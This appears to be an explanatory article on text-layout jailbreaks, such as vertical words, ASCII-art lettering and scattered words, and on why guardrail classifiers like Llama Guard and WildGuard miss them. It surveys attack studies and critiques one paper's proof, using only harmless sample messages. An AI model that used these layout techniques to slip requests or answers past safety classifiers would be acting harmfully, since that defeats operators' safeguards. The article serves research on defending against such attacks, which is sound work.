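# Jailbreaks via text layout: how the spatial arrangement of characters defeats guardrail classifiers

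## Guardrail classifiers and how they read text

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks use argument or pretence, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. Layout attacks instead hide a message in the arrangement of characters or words. A person can find the message by reading down a column or across a shape, but reading normally, left to right and top to bottom, yields only harmless text or nonsense.

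Text-layout attacks matter mostly because they can get past guardrail classifiers, the separate models that chatbot operators use to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Whether a column of letters can get past a classifier depends on where it sits in the system, what its makers trained it on, and how it receives text.

### One message, three checks

The language model that answers the user, called the target model in attack research, has some protection of its own. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further to decline certain requests or answer them safely. It is difficult to do this without making the model refuse ordinary questions. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling such requests safely and at not refusing ordinary questions. In a post on preparing Astra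 for release, OpenAI says it combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and backs them up with offline detection of abuse.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, describes a guardrail classifier (or guard) as a model whose only job is to decide whether content is safe and, if it isn't, which policy it breaks. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the target model receives it, and an output guard checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Some products use only one.

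Suppose a user asks the harmless programming question "How do I kill a Python process?" and the operator uses Meta's Llama Guard 4 to check both user prompts and model responses. The operator's software first inserts the question into a fixed template. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the template's contents as an instruction to check for unsafe content, a list of hazard categories, the conversation so far, and a request for a verdict. The guard should return only the word "safe". A guard that put too much weight on the word "kill" could instead return "unsafe", followed by a second line of category codes, such as S1 for violent crimes.

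The question then goes to the target model, whose refusal training may also block it. An over-cautious model might decline, saying it cannot help with violence, but a better one gives the command. The software then fills in the template again for the output check, this time with both the question and the answer, because the question gives context for judging the answer. If the verdict is again "safe", the user gets the command.

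According to Meta's model card for the guard, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, input filtering stops unsafe content early, whereas output filtering gives the target model a chance to handle an unsafe prompt well. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised refusals more. Output filtering can delay the reply, since the operator may have to hold back text until the guard has checked it. An attacker can hide a message from an input guard in the prompt, or from an output guard in the answer.

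### What guards learn from and what they return

Llama Guard 4 is a language model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its general-purpose models, and training the result for safety classification on the data behind two earlier guards, plus new multilingual and multi-image examples. It covers 14 hazard categories. It generates its verdict as text, but an operator can also get a numerical score from it. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for an earlier version, explains how to treat the probability of the verdict's first token as the probability of "unsafe" and compare it with a threshold. A text that scores 0.6 counts as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. An operator who raises the threshold therefore blocks less safe text but lets more unsafe text through.

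In Meta's in-house test of English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. Averaged over seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. The model card mentions no disguised text in this test, so the guard probably misses this many unsafe answers even when no attacker is trying to evade it. Meta also warns that the guard, as a language model, may itself be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and refers developers to a companion model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt rather than for harmful topics. Meta trained it on a large corpus of known vulnerabilities, a reasonable approach that limits its use against new attacks.

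WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), shows how much a guard depends on its training examples. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items, some of them lone prompts and others prompts with answers. Some prompts are direct requests and others are adversarial. The researchers made the adversarial prompts by collecting jailbreak tactics from real conversations and applying them to both harmful and harmless requests. They did most of the filtering with labels from GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and checked a sample against human judgement. The resulting guard has 7 billion parameters and, according to AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, works in English. It returns three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. For the Python question and a helpful reply, all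 three should be "no".

Rao and colleagues also retrained the guard without the synthetic adversarial prompts. Its F1 score on adversarial test prompts, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 85.5 to 77.1. These are 2024 results on a 2024 model, but it still holds that a guard gets better at the disguises it is trained on. The experiment gives no evidence that training on role-play and pretexts would help with words written vertically.

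The OpenAI Moderation API is a hosted service that classifies text or images sent by a developer's software. It returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its training data as public, licensed and user-provided material, with expert labels and some synthetic examples. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, and warns that thresholds may need resetting whenever it upgrades the model. Developers can request scores for a prompt and its answer along with the answer, but the target model still generates normally, so the developer's software has to check the scores before showing anything to the user.

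Accuracy varies widely by category. OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well the scores identify harmful text across all thresholds. A perfect result is 1. In OpenAI's September 2024 tests, the figure was 0.950 for sexual content and 0.747 for advice on illicit acts, a category that would include many jailbreak requests.

Perspective API, an older service that scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity, is still running as of October 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built it, will end the service on December 31, 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research. OpenAI, for example, used Perspective as the baseline for its own moderation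 model, and nobody will be able to rerun such comparisons against the live service after it closes.

### Tokens, attention and position

All the guards above receive text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and a program called a tokenizer does the cutting before the model starts work. The sentence "The gardener repotted the fern." might become:

`The` | ` gardener` | ` rep` | `otted` | ` the` | ` fern` | `.`

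Tokenizers split text differently, but a common word such as "fern" usually reaches the model as a single token, which the model has seen in thousands of contexts during training. The model receives the four letters separately only if someone writes them that way, for example on four successive lines.

The model uses context through attention. For each token, attention computes weights over the tokens available to it (in most chat models, the token itself and those before it) and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. At "otted", for instance, much of the weight might go to "rep", the first part of the verb, and to "gardener", the person who did the repotting. The model repeats this in many layers, and training determines which tokens get weight from which others.

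Attention weights by themselves carry little information about order, which is needed to distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Positional encoding adds information about each token's place in the text, so the fifth token differs from the second even when both are "the". The positions form a single sequence. A line break takes up a position like any other token, and the encoding doesn't separately record how far a character is from the left margin.

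Llama Guard 4's software cuts an image into square tiles and inserts separators that mark the image's horizontal and vertical axes. It adds no such separators to typed text, even when the author has laid the text out like a picture.

The guard and target models may well share these limits. Llama Guard 4 uses the same tokenizer as Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, the models Meta designed it to protect, so they all split a prompt's text into the same tokens. If the target model recovers a hidden word that the guard misses, the tokenizer can't fully explain the difference. More likely causes are differences in size, training and task. An attacker can tell the target model how to read the text, while the guard has been instructed only to classify the prompt.

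### Counting successes and false alarms

Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed by the study's own test. Studies of guards should also report a false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the guard flags, because a guard that flagged everything would bring the ASR down to zero but make the chatbot useless.

In a hypothetical test with 100 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless messages, the guard flags 30 of the harmless messages, so its false positive rate is 3%. The ASR depends on how a study defines success. Of the 100 attempts, 60 get past the input guard. The target model refuses 20 of those and answers 40, but only 15 of the answers contain anything harmful, and the rest are vague or irrelevant. The same attack therefore has an ASR of 60% if success means evading the guard, 40% if it means getting any answer other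 than a refusal, and 15% if it means getting harmful content.

Rao and colleagues used the middle kind of test. They sent 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts to Tulu-2, an open model, and had GPT-4 label each response as compliance or refusal. Adding WildGuard to check both prompts and responses cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0 to 1 out of 250 (0.4%). In the same test, a version of Aegis-Guard cut the ASR to 12.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 40 out of 250 (16%).

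The WildGuard figures are impressive, but they date from 2024, and the test prompts came from the same attack-generating framework as much of WildGuard's adversarial training data. A version of Tulu-2 with safety training on that family of prompts reached an attack success rate of 2.3% with no guard. The drop to 2.4% is therefore evidence about familiar attacks and doesn't predict how WildGuard would perform against layout attacks.

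People agree more readily on whether a response is a refusal than on whether it is harmful, which is a practical reason to count refusals instead of harm. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a sample of the training data, GPT-4's labels matched the human vote on 95% of items for refusal and 82% for harm.

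For layout attacks, the easier test, which checks only whether the target model complied, can mislead. Suppose an attacker hides the word "lantern" in a column, and the model misreads it as "pattern" and explains how to draw one. The test records a success even though the model answered the wrong request.

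## Which attacks count as layout attacks

In a layout attack, the position of characters or words on the page carries a message that the ordinary reading order does not. The test is to join all the lines in order and shrink every gap to a single space. If the message can no longer be recovered from the joined line, even by a reader with a key, the arrangement was carrying it; otherwise, the writer used some other disguise.

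The test removes more information than a guard loses, because a guard still receives the line breaks and spaces and could in principle work out from them which letters stand above which. *ASCIIEval* (2024), a set of tests on pictures made of typed characters, starts from the common hypothesis that language models pick up two-dimensional structure in this way. Whether a particular guard does so has to be tested, so the definition doesn't assume that layout attacks succeed. It does assume that the guard would block the same message in plain text, since otherwise the message would get through without the layout.

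### Vertical text, ASCII art and scattered text

Vertical text puts one letter of a word on each line, so that the word runs downwards. Here it is in an ordinary sentence:

```
She wrote H in red
          E
          L
          L
          O
```

Joined into one line, this becomes "She wrote H in red E L L O", with "in red" splitting the word "HELLO". In *VertAttack*, Rusert (2024) rewrote words this way to mislead text classifiers, reasoning that people can read in several directions but classifiers read only horizontally. Rusert's scenario is a person writing for other people on a website that screens comments, and the study doesn't include any chatbot jailbreaks.

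If the text contained only the column, joining its lines would give "H E L L O", and deleting the spaces would recover the word. A column on its own is therefore a borderline case, though it may still confuse a guard.

ASCII art forms large letters or pictures out of ordinary typed characters:

```
#   #  #####  #      #       ###
#   #  #      #      #      #   #
#####  ####   #      #      #   #
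#   #  #      #      #      #   #
#   #  #####  #####  #####   ###
```

Joined into one line, this is a run of number signs and spaces with no H, E, L or O. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used such lettering to hide a word of a request, and notes that the characters are generally meaningless in themselves and that people interpret their arrangement. *ASCIIBench* (2025) similarly describes the characters as visual building blocks instead of meaningful tokens.

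Scattered text puts whole words at chosen positions on successive lines, with other words around them. In this example, the first word of each line belongs to a greeting:

```
Hello was all the postcard said, apart
from a line about the weather and
the name of a small hotel whose
garden had won a prize.
```

On a wider page, the sentence would break in other places and the greeting would be lost. In *SpatialJB*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models hide harmful answers in six formats of this general type. In five of them, the hidden words stand at fixed places, such as the beginnings or ends of lines or along a diagonal. The sixth pads the words with filler, some of it in other languages, and gives them no fixed place. Mou and colleagues also built a defence that picks out words by position, so it doesn't cover the sixth format.

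These layouts differ in how much of the text they leave intact for a guard. In scattered text, "garden" stays whole, so a word that is offensive by itself could still trigger the guard, and the layout mainly hides how the words connect. Vertical text leaves only separate letters, and ASCII art replaces even the letters with shapes made of other characters.

Mou and colleagues instead group ASCII art with encodings and rarely used languages, as ways of replacing the carrier of a message, and treat spatial layout as something new. ASCII art does replace the letters, but for a defender it belongs with the layouts because it can't be read without its spatial arrangement. The H above becomes unreadable once its rows are joined and its gaps closed, whereas software can decode a single line of Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

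### Who reads the hidden message

A layout attack can cause harm only if its recipient can recover the message that the guard misses. The recipient is the target model when the attacker hides a request, or the human user when the target model hides an answer.

A hidden request works only if the target model recovers a word that the guard model misses, even though both receive the same characters in the same order. The target's size and the attacker's instructions help it recover the word. The target must also understand the word without triggering its refusal training, so a model that reads layouts well isn't necessarily easy to attack.

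The target model sometimes barely reads the layout. The best of the 2023 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-4, recognised about 25% of single drawn characters and about 3% of short sequences. Their attack relied partly on the models guessing the missing word from the plain text around the art. To that extent, the art only hid the sensitive word and did not convey it.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ArtPerception*, give more direct evidence that reading matters. They measured how well Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, recognised harmless letter sequences drawn and presented in eight ways, and then how it responded to harmful requests that used the same eight. Better recognition went with more harmful answers, with correlations between about 0.7 and 0.9 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Recognition did not correlate significantly with how often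 the model complied, possibly because it sometimes answered the wrong question, like the model that read "lantern" as "pattern". This evidence is thin because it comes from only eight settings on one old model.

Target models also perform poorly on large layouts. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports a word-search test on letter grids from 5×5 to 100×100, with words running in any of eight directions. Without extended thinking, a Claude model scored 95% on three-letter words in the five smallest grid sizes and 2% in the five largest. It scored 30% on six-letter words in the small grids. The Claude models claimed to have found the word almost every time. Newer models may do much better, and a word search is harder than a typical layout attack, in which the attacker can tell the model where the word is.

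A hidden answer works when a person can read it but the guard can't. The target model only has to write the layout, and the person usually knows where to look because they asked for it. Mou and colleagues largely assume that people can read their layouts. They had people check 3% of the results, but this was to verify the automatic scoring, not to measure how easily a user finds the message.

The evidence on vertical text is better. In *Seeing Things From Different Angles*, Allen, Tree and Playfoot (2026) asked people to decide whether strings of letters were English words. Participants did best with horizontal strings, less well with strings turned on their side, and worst with letters stacked in a column. Common words kept their advantage over rare ones in all three formats, which suggests that readers still recognised the stacked letters as words.

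In Rusert's study, crowdworkers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, without being told to read downwards. By majority vote of three, they were right about 77 of 100 reviews containing vertical words, compared with 81 of the originals. This is only indirect evidence that they read the columns, because a reader can sometimes judge a review without reading every word. When Rusert filled some of the blank space with random letters to defeat software that regroups the columns, the figure fell to 47, about chance. Scrambling the layout enough to get past a guardrail can therefore make the text unreadable to people too.

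A guard that could read every layout the target model can read would stop hidden requests, but it might still miss hidden answers. A model may be able to follow a rule for placing words without being able to read the result, and the attack still works because only the user has to read it.

### Disguises that fit on one line

Several older tricks look similar to layout attacks but fail the test:

| Disguise | HELLO becomes | How to recover it |
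|---|---|---|
| Reversal | OLLEH | Read from right to left |
| Cipher | IFMMP | Move each letter back one place in the alphabet |
| Look-alike character | H3LLO | Replace the 3 with an E |
| Inserted spaces | H E L L O | Delete the spaces |

All four fit on one line, so a defender has no arrangement of lines to remove. Reversal comes closest to being a layout attack because the order of the letters carries the message. In *FlipAttack*, Liu, He and colleagues (2024) flipped the text of harmful prompts and guided the target model to flip it back. But OLLEH is the same string wherever it appears on the page, and a defender can reverse it without knowing about rows and columns.

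Ciphers and look-alike characters change which characters appear, regardless of their position on the page. Like many layouts, look-alikes depend on how a person sees the text. Some use letters from other alphabets that look identical on screen, so a person sees an ordinary word while the guard receives a different string.

Removing the extra spaces reveals a word whose letters have been spaced apart, but not a word written vertically next to other words. When Rusert tried it, removing extra spaces did little once the attack accounted for it. Rusert also tried regrouping the letters by column, which restored nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy as long as the blank space contained no random letters.

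### Images, poems, tables and Japanese

A photograph of a sign that reads HELLO can get past a guard that handles only text, but it isn't a layout attack. It works because the word is in an image instead of text. Software that extracts the text recovers the letters in their ordinary order.

A layout inside an image may survive text extraction, though. *GutenOCR* (2026) describes a system that reads document images and has an output format that preserves the position of each line using only spaces and line breaks. A column of letters in the image could then become a column of letters in plain text. Rusert found that vertical words still misled classifiers after being converted to an image and back to text with extraction software. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to the extracted text, whatever its source.

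An acrostic poem whose lines begin with H, E, L, L and O hides a message in its layout, but it is not an attack because the message is harmless. Mou and colleagues' defence makes this distinction by checking the hidden words. It blocked a poem that concealed an insult to a politician and allowed a text that concealed "I love you very much".

Acrostics also expose a weakness in the test. If every line is a complete sentence, a reader can join the lines and still pick out the first word of each, because the full stops show where each line began. Strictly, then, the message survives the removal of the layout. This should still count as the same attack, since the text looks the same on the page and defeats a guard for the same reason. Defenders who search the beginnings of lines should also search the beginnings of sentences.

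Tables openly rely on position for part of their information. If the lines of a train timetable are joined, every time is still there, but it is no longer clear which station each belongs to. The timetable is harmless because reading down a column gives only more times. *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions other everyday uses of vertical arrangement, including sums, word puzzles and tree diagrams. A guard that flagged all columns would flag these too, which would raise its false positive rate.

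The ordinary reading order depends on the script. In traditional Japanese writing, characters run down the page in columns arranged from right to left. A document normally stores the characters in reading order and leaves the direction to the display software, so the guardrail classifier receives them in the right sequence. Vertical Japanese does not count as a layout attack, because the same text can be set horizontally without losing anything.

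Someone can imitate vertical text by typing one row across several columns and then a line break. The guard then receives characters from different columns mixed together, just as it would in an attack, even if the message is a harmless haiku. Not every reader would find the format odd. *The effects of text direction of different text lengths on Chinese reading* notes that Chinese suits both horizontal and vertical reading, whereas native English speakers read vertical text much more slowly. Japanese probably suits both directions too.

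### An attack that only looks like ASCII art

*ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) is not a layout attack, despite its name. It presents harmful requests as pieces of typed artwork and asks for artistic feedback. The symbols form no recognisable picture, and the request stays in plain, normally spelled words that would be just as readable if the symbols were deleted and the lines joined.

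The attack disguises a dangerous question as a request for help with a drawing, so it belongs with jailbreaks that frame requests as novels or role-play. It also differs from the method of Jiang and colleagues, in which the target model has to identify a word that appears only as ASCII art.

Gu and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on eight harmful topics and compared each framed request with a direct question on the same subject. Their main automatic judge rated 62% of the answers to framed requests harmful, against 42% of the answers to direct questions. Four other judges also rated answers to framed requests harmful more often, with the increase ranging from about 8 to 20 percentage points across all five judges. On two small Llama models, however, the main judge rated answers to framed requests harmful less often than answers to direct questions.

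The framed prompts also contained a scene description and a list of missing details, which the direct questions left out, so some of the increase may come from the extra information rather than the artistic pretext. Gu and colleagues suggest that the symbols may also contribute, as a kind of visual noise that refusal training rarely includes, but the comparison can't isolate that effect either. Even if the symbols matter, they don't spell anything, so no part of the request depends on their position.

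Ten of the eleven models ran with no separate guard, and the eleventh ran on a hosted service whose safeguards are unknown. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the pretext would get past an input guard. Such a guard would receive the whole request in its ordinary order, and reading down the columns would reveal nothing more. It would have to recognise a harmful request behind a pretext, a kind of disguise that WildGuard's training data included.

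## Why flattening a page into a sequence hides words

On a page, a letter's neighbours include the letters directly above and below it. In the sequence a guard receives, a whole line of other characters may separate these letters. The distances are easy to calculate, but they aren't enough to predict whether a guard can still find the word.

### How far apart the letters end up

Number the rows and columns of a page from zero, and suppose that every line has w characters followed by a line break. A full line then takes up w + 1 places in the sequence, so the character in row r and column c lands at index r(w + 1) + c. Here is CAT written downwards in lines of 20 characters, with dots standing for the rest of the text:

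```
....C...............
....A...............
....T...............
```

All three letters are in column 4. C is at index 4, A at 21 + 4 = 25, and T at 42 + 4 = 46. Each letter comes 21 places after the one above it, instead of one place as in ordinary writing. If the word ran diagonally, moving one column to the right with each line, its letters would be 22 places apart. With 80-character lines, the letters of a vertical word would be 81 places apart.

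The calculation also works in reverse. Dividing 25 by 21 gives 1 with remainder 4, so A belongs in row 1, column 4. When lines differ in length, a program can count the line breaks before a character to get its row, and the characters since the last break to get its column. Flattening therefore loses nothing as long as the line breaks and spaces stay in the text. The layout is lost if the operator's software strips them out before the guard runs. It is also missing when the display creates the lines, because a window that wraps a long line adds no line break to the stored text, so the guard's input doesn't show where the line ended on the reader's screen.

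This is harder for a language model than for this program because the model receives tokens, which vary in length. Li, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Understand Layout*, found that the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could put up to 81 spaces into one token, while Llama 2's could put in at most 15. If the dots around CAT were spaces, A might come only three or four tokens after C. If they were words, the gap would vary from line to line with the words used. Either way, the letters would no longer come at regular steps of 21. To work out that A is under C, the model has to know how many characters each token contains and add them up.

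*Stuck in the Matrix*, the study with the word searches, gives some evidence that this counting is an obstacle. It also tested whether models from 2024 and early 2025 could say which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X. OpenAI's tokenizer made each dot its own token when there were spaces between the dots, but could combine up to about 32 dots into one token when there weren't. The models were significantly more accurate without the spaces, probably because they had less to count.

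### Broken words and diluted phrases

Writing a word vertically splits it into several tokens. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, has a single token for "vertical". When Li, Wang and colleagues wrote the word downwards, it became 15 tokens, one for each of its eight letters and seven line breaks. The single token carries a meaning learned in training, whereas the letter tokens mean very little by themselves.

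This loss hardly depends on how far apart the letters are in the sequence. In a column with no other text beside it, w is 1, so each letter comes only two places after the one above, yet the word is already broken up. Text on either side of the column moves the letters further apart and makes the word harder to reassemble.

Li, Wang and colleagues also plotted attention weights in the same model for a sentence from a film review that called a character "miserable". When the word ran horizontally, the model linked it strongly to the label "negative". When it ran downwards, none of its pieces had a strong link to the label, and the model misclassified the review. A second sentence, containing an insult, showed a similar pattern. These examples illustrate the problem but can't establish its cause, because a model that failed to recognise the word for any reason would probably show the same weak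 link.

Scattered text keeps each word intact but separates the words of a phrase. Suppose each of four ten-word lines begins with one word of "meet me at noon", in order. When the lines are flattened into a sequence, nine other words come between each word of the phrase and the next. To find the phrase, the guard has to connect four words out of forty, and the other thirty-six already make sense as a harmless text.

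Filler would reduce the attention on each message word even if distance had no effect. A token's attention weights are scaled to add up to 1, so every extra token takes some of the total. Suppose each message word has a weight of 15 before scaling and each filler word has a weight of 1. With no filler, each of the four message words gets 25% of the attention. With 36 filler words, each message word gets 15/96, or about 16%.

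A guard could therefore be good at putting spelled-out words back together and still miss a scattered phrase.

### The argument from distance

Mou and colleagues claim to prove that scattered text exploits a structural weakness of transformers, the kind of model that nearly all current guards use. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Flattening a page destroys the adjacency of tokens that are neighbours on the page.
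2. Attention between two tokens falls exponentially as the distance between them in the sequence grows.
3. A guard therefore can't connect the words of a scattered message, and misses it.

Mou and colleagues define a token's visual neighbours as those one step away in any direction, including diagonally. A token in the middle of a grid has eight such neighbours, but only two tokens are next to it in the sequence. Their proof shows only that these two sets of neighbours differ. Their conclusion that visual proximity is "irreversibly lost" doesn't follow, because the index calculation recovers it. Their own defence relies on recovering it, by rebuilding a grid from the line breaks and character positions. The scoring in *GutenOCR* also depends on recovering it, since scrambled columns in a plain string count as errors.

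Flattening a grid into a sequence can preserve every entry but leave relations such as column alignment implicit. *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "serialization friction". A person can see that two letters line up, whereas a model has to infer it from line breaks and token lengths. That makes words that depend on alignment harder to read, perhaps much harder, but not impossible.

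The claim about exponential decay has a more serious problem. In an ordinary transformer, the model computes a score for each pair of tokens, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and scales the results to add up to 1. Mou and colleagues multiply the score by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance:

```
weight before scaling = exp(score × factor)
factor shrinks in proportion to exp(−α × distance)
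```

α is a positive number that sets how fast the factor shrinks. They take this form from what they call the standard locality bias of transformers, so the proof assumes the decay. Their conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant this assumption, because the factor is inside the exponential. As the distance grows, the factor approaches 0, so the score also approaches 0, and e to the power of 0 is 1. A distant token therefore gets the same weight as a neutral token, one that the model neither favours nor ignores.

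With a score of 3 and α set to 0.1 (both chosen for illustration), and with the weight falling from the same starting point in both columns, the difference looks like this:

| Distance in tokens | Weight from the stated formula | Weight if it fell exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 21 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

At 21 tokens, the stated formula gives a lower weight than exponential decay. By 100 tokens, the formula's weight has levelled off, while exponential decay has reduced the token's weight to almost nothing. Oddly, the formula also gives irrelevant tokens more weight as they move away. A token with a score of −3 has a weight of about 0.07 when adjacent, and this rises towards 1 with distance.

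Mou and colleagues could get the exponential fall they want by subtracting from the score a penalty proportional to distance, but their appendix does not do this. It also uses one symbol for both the attention between a particular pair of tokens and a sum over all the tokens in the context, which makes the last step hard to follow.

Part of the argument can still be saved, because in a text of 1,000 tokens, a token with neutral weight gets roughly a thousandth of the attention, which may be too little for a guard to detect a phrase. But this is the same dilution effect as before, and it depends on how much other text there is. It would affect a message at the end of a long document as much as one scattered through a poem.

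Steep exponential decay would also imply that guards fail on plain text. Llama Guard 4's template puts the list of hazard categories before the conversation, often hundreds of tokens from the point where the guard gives its verdict. A guard that couldn't use distant tokens would be unable to apply that list to any input.

Guards did miss most of the scattered messages in Mou and colleagues' tests, so the attack is real even though the proof fails.

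### The same words in a different order

Mou and colleagues also compared an insulting sentence in its ordinary form with the same sentence hidden in a text of praise, its words spread down the page. Similarity between tokens fell from 0.9419 in the ordinary form to 0.5846 in the hidden one. In their introduction, they describe these figures as similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, but in their theoretical section they attribute the same figures to "attention heatmaps". These are different quantities, and only a fall in attention would bear directly on the claim about decay.

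Whichever it is, the comparison changes two things at once. The scattered version separates the words of the insult, but it also adds words of praise that have little to do with them. Average similarity would probably fall if someone simply put the praise after the insult. Using "meet me at noon" as the message, a fuller test would include four versions:

| Version | Filler present | Message words together | Line breaks kept |
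|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | No | Yes | None needed |
| Message, then filler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scattered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scattered, lines joined | Yes | No | No |

The "message, then filler" version has exactly the same words as the scattered version. If a guard missed the message equally often in both, dilution would be enough to explain the failure. If it caught "meet me at noon" only when those words were together, word order would matter too. Joining the lines would then show whether the line breaks had helped the guard detect the message.

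The closest study to this control is not about jailbreaks. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of labelled items, such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple", and asked which item two of the groups had in common. They kept the items and tokens the same and changed only the order. One version kept each group's items together, and the others split the groups into more and more fragments until all four were fully interleaved.

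Accuracy fell from 36% to 24% with eight items per group, and from 33% to 11% with sixteen. Each doubling of the number of fragments lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.6). Since the content never changed, dilution can't explain the drop, which shows that separating related items makes them harder to connect.

This is good evidence for the weaker version of Mou and colleagues' argument, with some limits. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small one from 2024, and it did badly even when the groups were together. Finding a shared number is also a very different task from recognising a threat. Ma and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, so the result doesn't show that attention decays with distance, exponentially or otherwise.

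Their main experiment comes closer to reading down a column. They gave three small models from 2024 the same 256-cell tables, written out either row by row or column by column, and asked for the value at a particular row and column. In the column-by-column version, each column's name stood next to its values. This version won by 35 to 59 percentage points on tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, but the row-by-row version won by 42 to 54 points on tables with 64 rows and 4 columns.

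The wrong answers show that one of the models could stay on a line but couldn't tell which of the 64 values belonged under which heading. When it read the widest tables row by row, 69% of its answers came from the correct row but only 4% from the correct column. A guard faces a similar problem when it has to match each letter with the one below it on the next line. The word searches in *Stuck in the Matrix* fit this pattern. Models did best on words running left to right, next best on words running right to left, where the letters are in the wrong order but still close together, and worst on words running upwards.

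### Models that can read a layout

If flattening really destroyed the arrangement of a page, no model that receives plain text could answer questions about it. Li, Duan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with shopping lists placed in different corners of a page:

```
A              B
apples         soap
bread          candles
```

They asked what was on a particular list, or on the list in a particular corner. They then replaced every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space and asked again. Across seven models, keeping the layout raised scores by 8 to 33 points on a 100-point scale that combines completeness and accuracy. Llama 2 13B gained the least, from 53 to 62, and GPT-4 Turbo the most, from 65 to 99.

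The gain overstates how well the models read in two dimensions. Collapsing the spaces also removed the boundaries between items, so that "jet skis" could run into the text before it, and made the questions about corners impossible to answer. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 99 is better evidence of this ability than its gain of 33, because items from two lists often shared a line, and a model could hardly have assigned nearly all of them correctly without using their horizontal position.

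The researchers then kept the positions but filled the gaps with other characters. GPT-4 Turbo scored 94 with a rare accent mark and 85 with the letter "a". GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 88 with spaces to 46 with the letter "a", below the 62 it scored with no layout. Layout attacks usually surround the message with filler, so a model that can follow columns across blank space may lose them in a page full of text. The number of tokens in the gaps may have changed along with the characters, so the test doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of distracting letters.

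These models are now outdated, but newer ones can read simple layouts too. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grids of up to eight objects drawn in typed characters, asking where one object stood in relation to another. From the grid alone, GPT-4.1 answered 90.1% correctly and Qwen3-235B answered 89.0%, both slightly better than from a description in words. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, answered only 39.9% correctly. That comparison is relevant to guards, which are often about as small as Qwen2.5-7B.

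The prompts for all of these models began with five worked examples, and each question named the objects to look for. A guard usually gets neither kind of help. It isn't told whether a page contains a hidden message or where the message starts.

Huang and colleagues also found that models read grids better than they drew them. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5% when turning grids into descriptions and 53.6% when turning descriptions into grids. If this carried over to hidden answers, a target model might struggle to write a layout that a capable guard could read. It probably doesn't carry over to the simplest layouts, because starting each line with a given word involves only one constraint, rather than the many a model must satisfy at once to draw a map.

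*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) reports that models trained only on text and code had a coarse internal representation of a picture's layout before they began writing the program to draw it. The representation reflected only the layout that the prompt implied. This counts against the idea that text-only models have no sense of two dimensions, but the study concerns drawing, so it doesn't show that the models could find a word in a column.

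### Too few examples, or too little room to work

Perhaps guards miss words hidden by layout mainly because their makers haven't trained or instructed them to check for them. The disguises in WildGuard's training data were mostly forms of argument and pretence, and Llama Guard 4's template doesn't tell it to try reading down the columns. If so, the same model could read the same tokens with different training or instructions.

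Instructions alone don't seem to be enough for a model to read vertical text reliably. When Li, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 that some words in a film review ran vertically and asked it to reconstruct them, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, whereas with three worked examples it rose by 26. The examples didn't change the tokenizer or the model's parameters, so neither can have made the vertical words unreadable.

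Training data also affects how well models read layouts. Li, Duan and colleagues suspected that models learn about text alignment from program code, where indentation often carries meaning. They trained five models further on 100,000 ordinary instructions containing no long runs of spaces, then repeated the training with 100,000 code-related examples added. All five read layouts better with the code, by 1 to 18 points. Adding questions about neatly aligned tables made all five worse, so training a guard on text with columns won't necessarily teach it to read them.

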